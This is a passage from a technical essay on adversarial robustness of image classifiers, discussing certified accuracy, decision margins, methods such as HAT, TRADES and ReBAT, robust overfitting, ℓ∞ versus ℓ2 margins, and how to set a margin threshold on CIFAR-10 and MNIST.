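Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at a budget of 0.4. On the algorithm's 100 digits, the network's predictions matched the original labels 96 per cent of the time but the human labels only 63 per cent of the time. On the 50 handmade digits, they matched the human labels 12 per cent of the time. The proof behind the 87 per cent is correct, but certified accuracy counts every unchanged prediction as a success, even when the perturbation has turned the digit into a different one.

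Adversarial training has the same side effect. An ordinary network matched the new human label on 33 per cent of the 21 digits that the algorithm had successfully altered with a budget of 0.3, while a network adversarially trained at that budget matched it on none. The match rate fell as the training budget grew, and was lower than the ordinary network's even with budgets below 0.1.

A simplified version of an example by Tramèr and colleagues shows that ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. The true class is the sign of an input's first number, which is +½ or −½. The second number, +1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the class in general, but its sign matches the class in 99 per cent of a tidied-up dataset. A classifier that uses only the second number scores 99 per cent on this dataset under any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1. But changing the first number by slightly more than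 ½ changes the true class without changing the classifier's prediction.

The limits are less certain for natural images. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and other work in which perturbations of 32/255 could turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. Both are far above the usual budget of 8/255, but 32/255 is also MMA's threshold.

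The limit also depends on the direction of the change. In one ImageNet photograph, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is invisible. A network with a margin above 19 on this photograph would still classify the pineapple as a goldfinch, and one with a smaller margin may change its prediction after a harmless change. No ℓp distance avoids this conflict. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always agrees with the true classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

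### Excess distance in some directions

R is the distance to the boundary in the nearest direction. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) also defines a margin along a single direction, which is the distance to the boundary in that direction. If the boundary is 9/255 from an image in the nearest direction and 30/255 in another, R = 9/255. Moving the boundary farther away in the second direction does not increase R, but it may enclose images of another class.

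Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found that adversarial training does extend the margin along some adversarial directions more than is warranted, and they blame this for the loss of clean accuracy. Their remedy, Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), adds deliberately mislabelled examples:

1. Attack the image x to find a perturbation δ, as in TRADES.
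2. Ask an ordinarily trained network for its label at x + δ.
3. Train the new network to predict that label at x + 2δ, the helper example.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) presents HAT as TRADES with this extra term in the loss. If δ uses the full budget of 8/255, the helper example lies 16/255 from the image. When the ordinary network gives a wrong label at x + δ, the loss trains the model to predict the true class at 8/255 and the wrong one at 16/255, which puts the boundary between those distances. A margin term with γ = 16/255 stops pushing the boundary outwards at that distance but doesn't pull it back, as HAT does here. If the ordinary network still gives the true label at x + δ, the helper example pushes the boundary out instead.

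On CIFAR-10, *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists a HAT-trained ResNet-18 with 84.90 per cent clean accuracy and 49.08 per cent under AutoAttack. A larger WideResNet-34-10 has 86.12 and 51.75 per cent. There is no TRADES network trained in the same way to compare with, so these figures don't show how much HAT gains. *HALO* (2025) summarises the original comparison as showing that HAT has a better trade-off than TRADES at similar robust accuracy.

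### Whether the margin causes the loss of accuracy

Yang and colleagues argue that robustness need not reduce accuracy. They prove that if any two possible inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every input correctly and withstands every perturbation smaller than r. This classifier picks the class nearest to the input. Since a perturbation of 8/255 is far below half the measured distances between classes on CIFAR-10, they conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods.

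The measurements cover only the images in the datasets, while the theorem concerns all possible images. The classifier in the proof also needs the distance to every possible image of a class, which nobody knows. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows how much this matters by constructing a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with perfect clean accuracy. Yet every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51 per cent on these tasks, close to guessing between two classes.

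In these tasks, the sign of one fragile input number always gives the label. The other numbers are robust and also determine the label, but the rule linking them to it differs from task to task. The learner cannot work out the rule for combinations it hasn't seen. So a robust classifier may exist and still be impossible to learn from the available data.

Adding data raises both clean and robust accuracy, as we would expect if a shortage of data is the problem. The DyART network trained with generated images withstands AutoAttack on about 64 per cent of test images. Its clean accuracy is almost the same as that of the ordinarily trained network in Yang and colleagues' tests (93.69 against 93.81 per cent), although the architectures and training data differ. A margin of 8/255 therefore doesn't rule out high clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

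With a fixed amount of data, however, asking for more robustness still lowers clean accuracy. Liang and colleagues trained networks with increasing ε and found that clean accuracy kept falling while the gains in robust accuracy shrank. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports results for ReBAT, a recent form of adversarial training designed to improve this trade-off, using a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the version of each network that did best during training.

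| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| ReBAT, budget raised to 10/255 late in training | 77.57% | 50.91% |
| RPAT++ | 82.63% | 51.00% |

The larger budget lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points, or about 19 test images. RPAT++, the paper's own method, is designed to make predictions change smoothly as the perturbation grows. It did slightly better on both measures without the larger budget.

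*Robust Alignment* (2026) suggests that the images closest to the boundary account for part of this drop in clean accuracy. Reducing the training perturbation for these images hardly affected robustness, and setting it to 0.8/255 improved clean accuracy. The method built on this finding also attacks two augmented copies of each image, mixes the results, and trains the network so that its prediction on the mixture matches the same mixture of its predictions on the unattacked copies. The paper reports improvements in both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

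These results are consistent if the loss in accuracy depends on which images get the extra margin. The classes are far enough apart to allow a margin of 8/255, but using the same budget for every image directs training effort to images that contribute little to robust accuracy, and with limited data the resulting boundary is less accurate on new images.

### From training images to test images

A network can have large margins on its training images and much smaller ones on test images. Robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy on test images late in training, widens this difference. Yang and colleagues measured the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images on CIFAR-10, using a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031. They also tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

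| Training method | Clean, test | Robust, training | Robust, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| – with dropout | 85.20% | 87.12% | 43.07% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |
| – with dropout | 84.69% | 78.81% | 52.32% |

Under adversarial training, the attack failed on 93 per cent of the training images but on only 44 per cent of the test images. This gap of 50 points is three times the gap in clean accuracy. Dropout narrowed the robustness gap for both adversarial training and TRADES, but improved robust test accuracy only for TRADES.

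Theory gives one reason why more data helps. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the robust error on new images by the robust error on the training images plus a term that depends on the network's weights. In an earlier bound that *S2O* builds on, this term is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

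According to Yang and colleagues, Rice and colleagues found that, of several remedies for robust overfitting, only stopping training early helped to some degree. Newer methods can avoid the decline in robustness late in training. ReBAT's final network has 50.70 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.72 per cent for its best version.

This gap is a reason to set γ above the attacker's budget. In the adversarially trained network, a margin term with γ = 8/255 would have no effect on about 93 per cent of the training images, although more than half of the test images still fail at that budget. With γ = 16/255, the term would also act on training images with margins between 8/255 and 16/255. But ReBAT's result with the larger budget suggests that extra margin on training images may help little on test images.

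### From one norm to another

A margin in one norm guarantees little in another. For an image with d numbers, the two input margins satisfy

R∞ ≤ R₂ ≤ √d · R∞

where √d is about 55 on CIFAR-10. An ℓ∞ margin of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 margin of only 0.031, one sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An ℓ2 margin of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ margin of about 2.3/255.

Two linear classifiers can even rank in opposite orders by logit gap and by ℓ∞ input-space margin. The earlier example, with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, has a logit gap of 0.9, while a classifier that uses a single input coordinate with weight 1 has a gap of 0.4.

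| | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on all numbers | 7.5/255 | 1.62 |
| Weight on one number | 102/255 | 0.40 |

The first classifier withstands the usual ℓ2 attacker but not the ℓ∞ attacker, and the second does the reverse.

Tramèr and colleagues' human study also includes a test across norms. Their algorithm turned 55 of 100 digits into other digits by changing about 26 pixels in each, by any amount. An ordinary network agreed with the new human label on 80 per cent of these digits, an ℓ∞-trained network on 56 per cent and an ℓ2-trained network on 27 per cent. Training against one kind of perturbation had made both networks less responsive to another kind that changed the class. Robustness carries over less easily, and Tramèr and colleagues note that a network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4, even in the same norm.

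Rotations and shifts lie outside the usual budgets for both norms. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ distance of 255/255, although the picture looks the same. An ℓ∞ margin of 16/255 gives no protection against such a shift, so training must include these changes separately. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on small rotations and shifts combined with ℓ∞ perturbations. As the ℓ∞ budget grew, robust accuracy became harder to achieve, but the networks agreed with people on altered digits more often than networks trained without rotations and shifts.

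### One threshold or one for each image

For ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, these limits suggest that γ should be somewhat above 8/255, because margins shrink on test images, and below about 25/255, where perturbations start to change the class people see. DyART's 16/255 is within this range and MMA's 32/255 is above it, but MMA can use a high threshold because it trains each image at its own boundary point.

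The case for individual values is stronger for the ε of adversarial training than for γ. Liang and colleagues measure each image's margin with DeepFool on an adversarially trained network and use it to set that image's ε. Misclassified images get no perturbation. Among correctly classified images, the 40 per cent with the smallest margins all get an ε equal to the largest margin in their group, the next 30 per cent get their group's average margin, and the rest get the smallest margin in theirs.

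This still gives an image 1/255 from the decision boundary a budget that reaches well past it, and adversarial training raises only an upper bound on R at such a budget. Liang and colleagues report higher clean accuracy with competitive robust accuracy, but they also train the network to match the logits of a less robust teacher, so the individual budgets may not be the main cause.

MMA and DyART already adapt to each image, so γ only determines when they stop increasing its margin. A separate γ for each image would be useful where a single value exceeds the margin that some images can have. A simple cap is half the distance to the nearest training image of another class. On CIFAR-10 this cap is at least 27/255 for every image, so it would change nothing at γ = 16/255. On SVHN it would lower γ for the closest pairs. A cap based on where the true class changes would be stricter, but a person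 would have to judge where that happens for each image.
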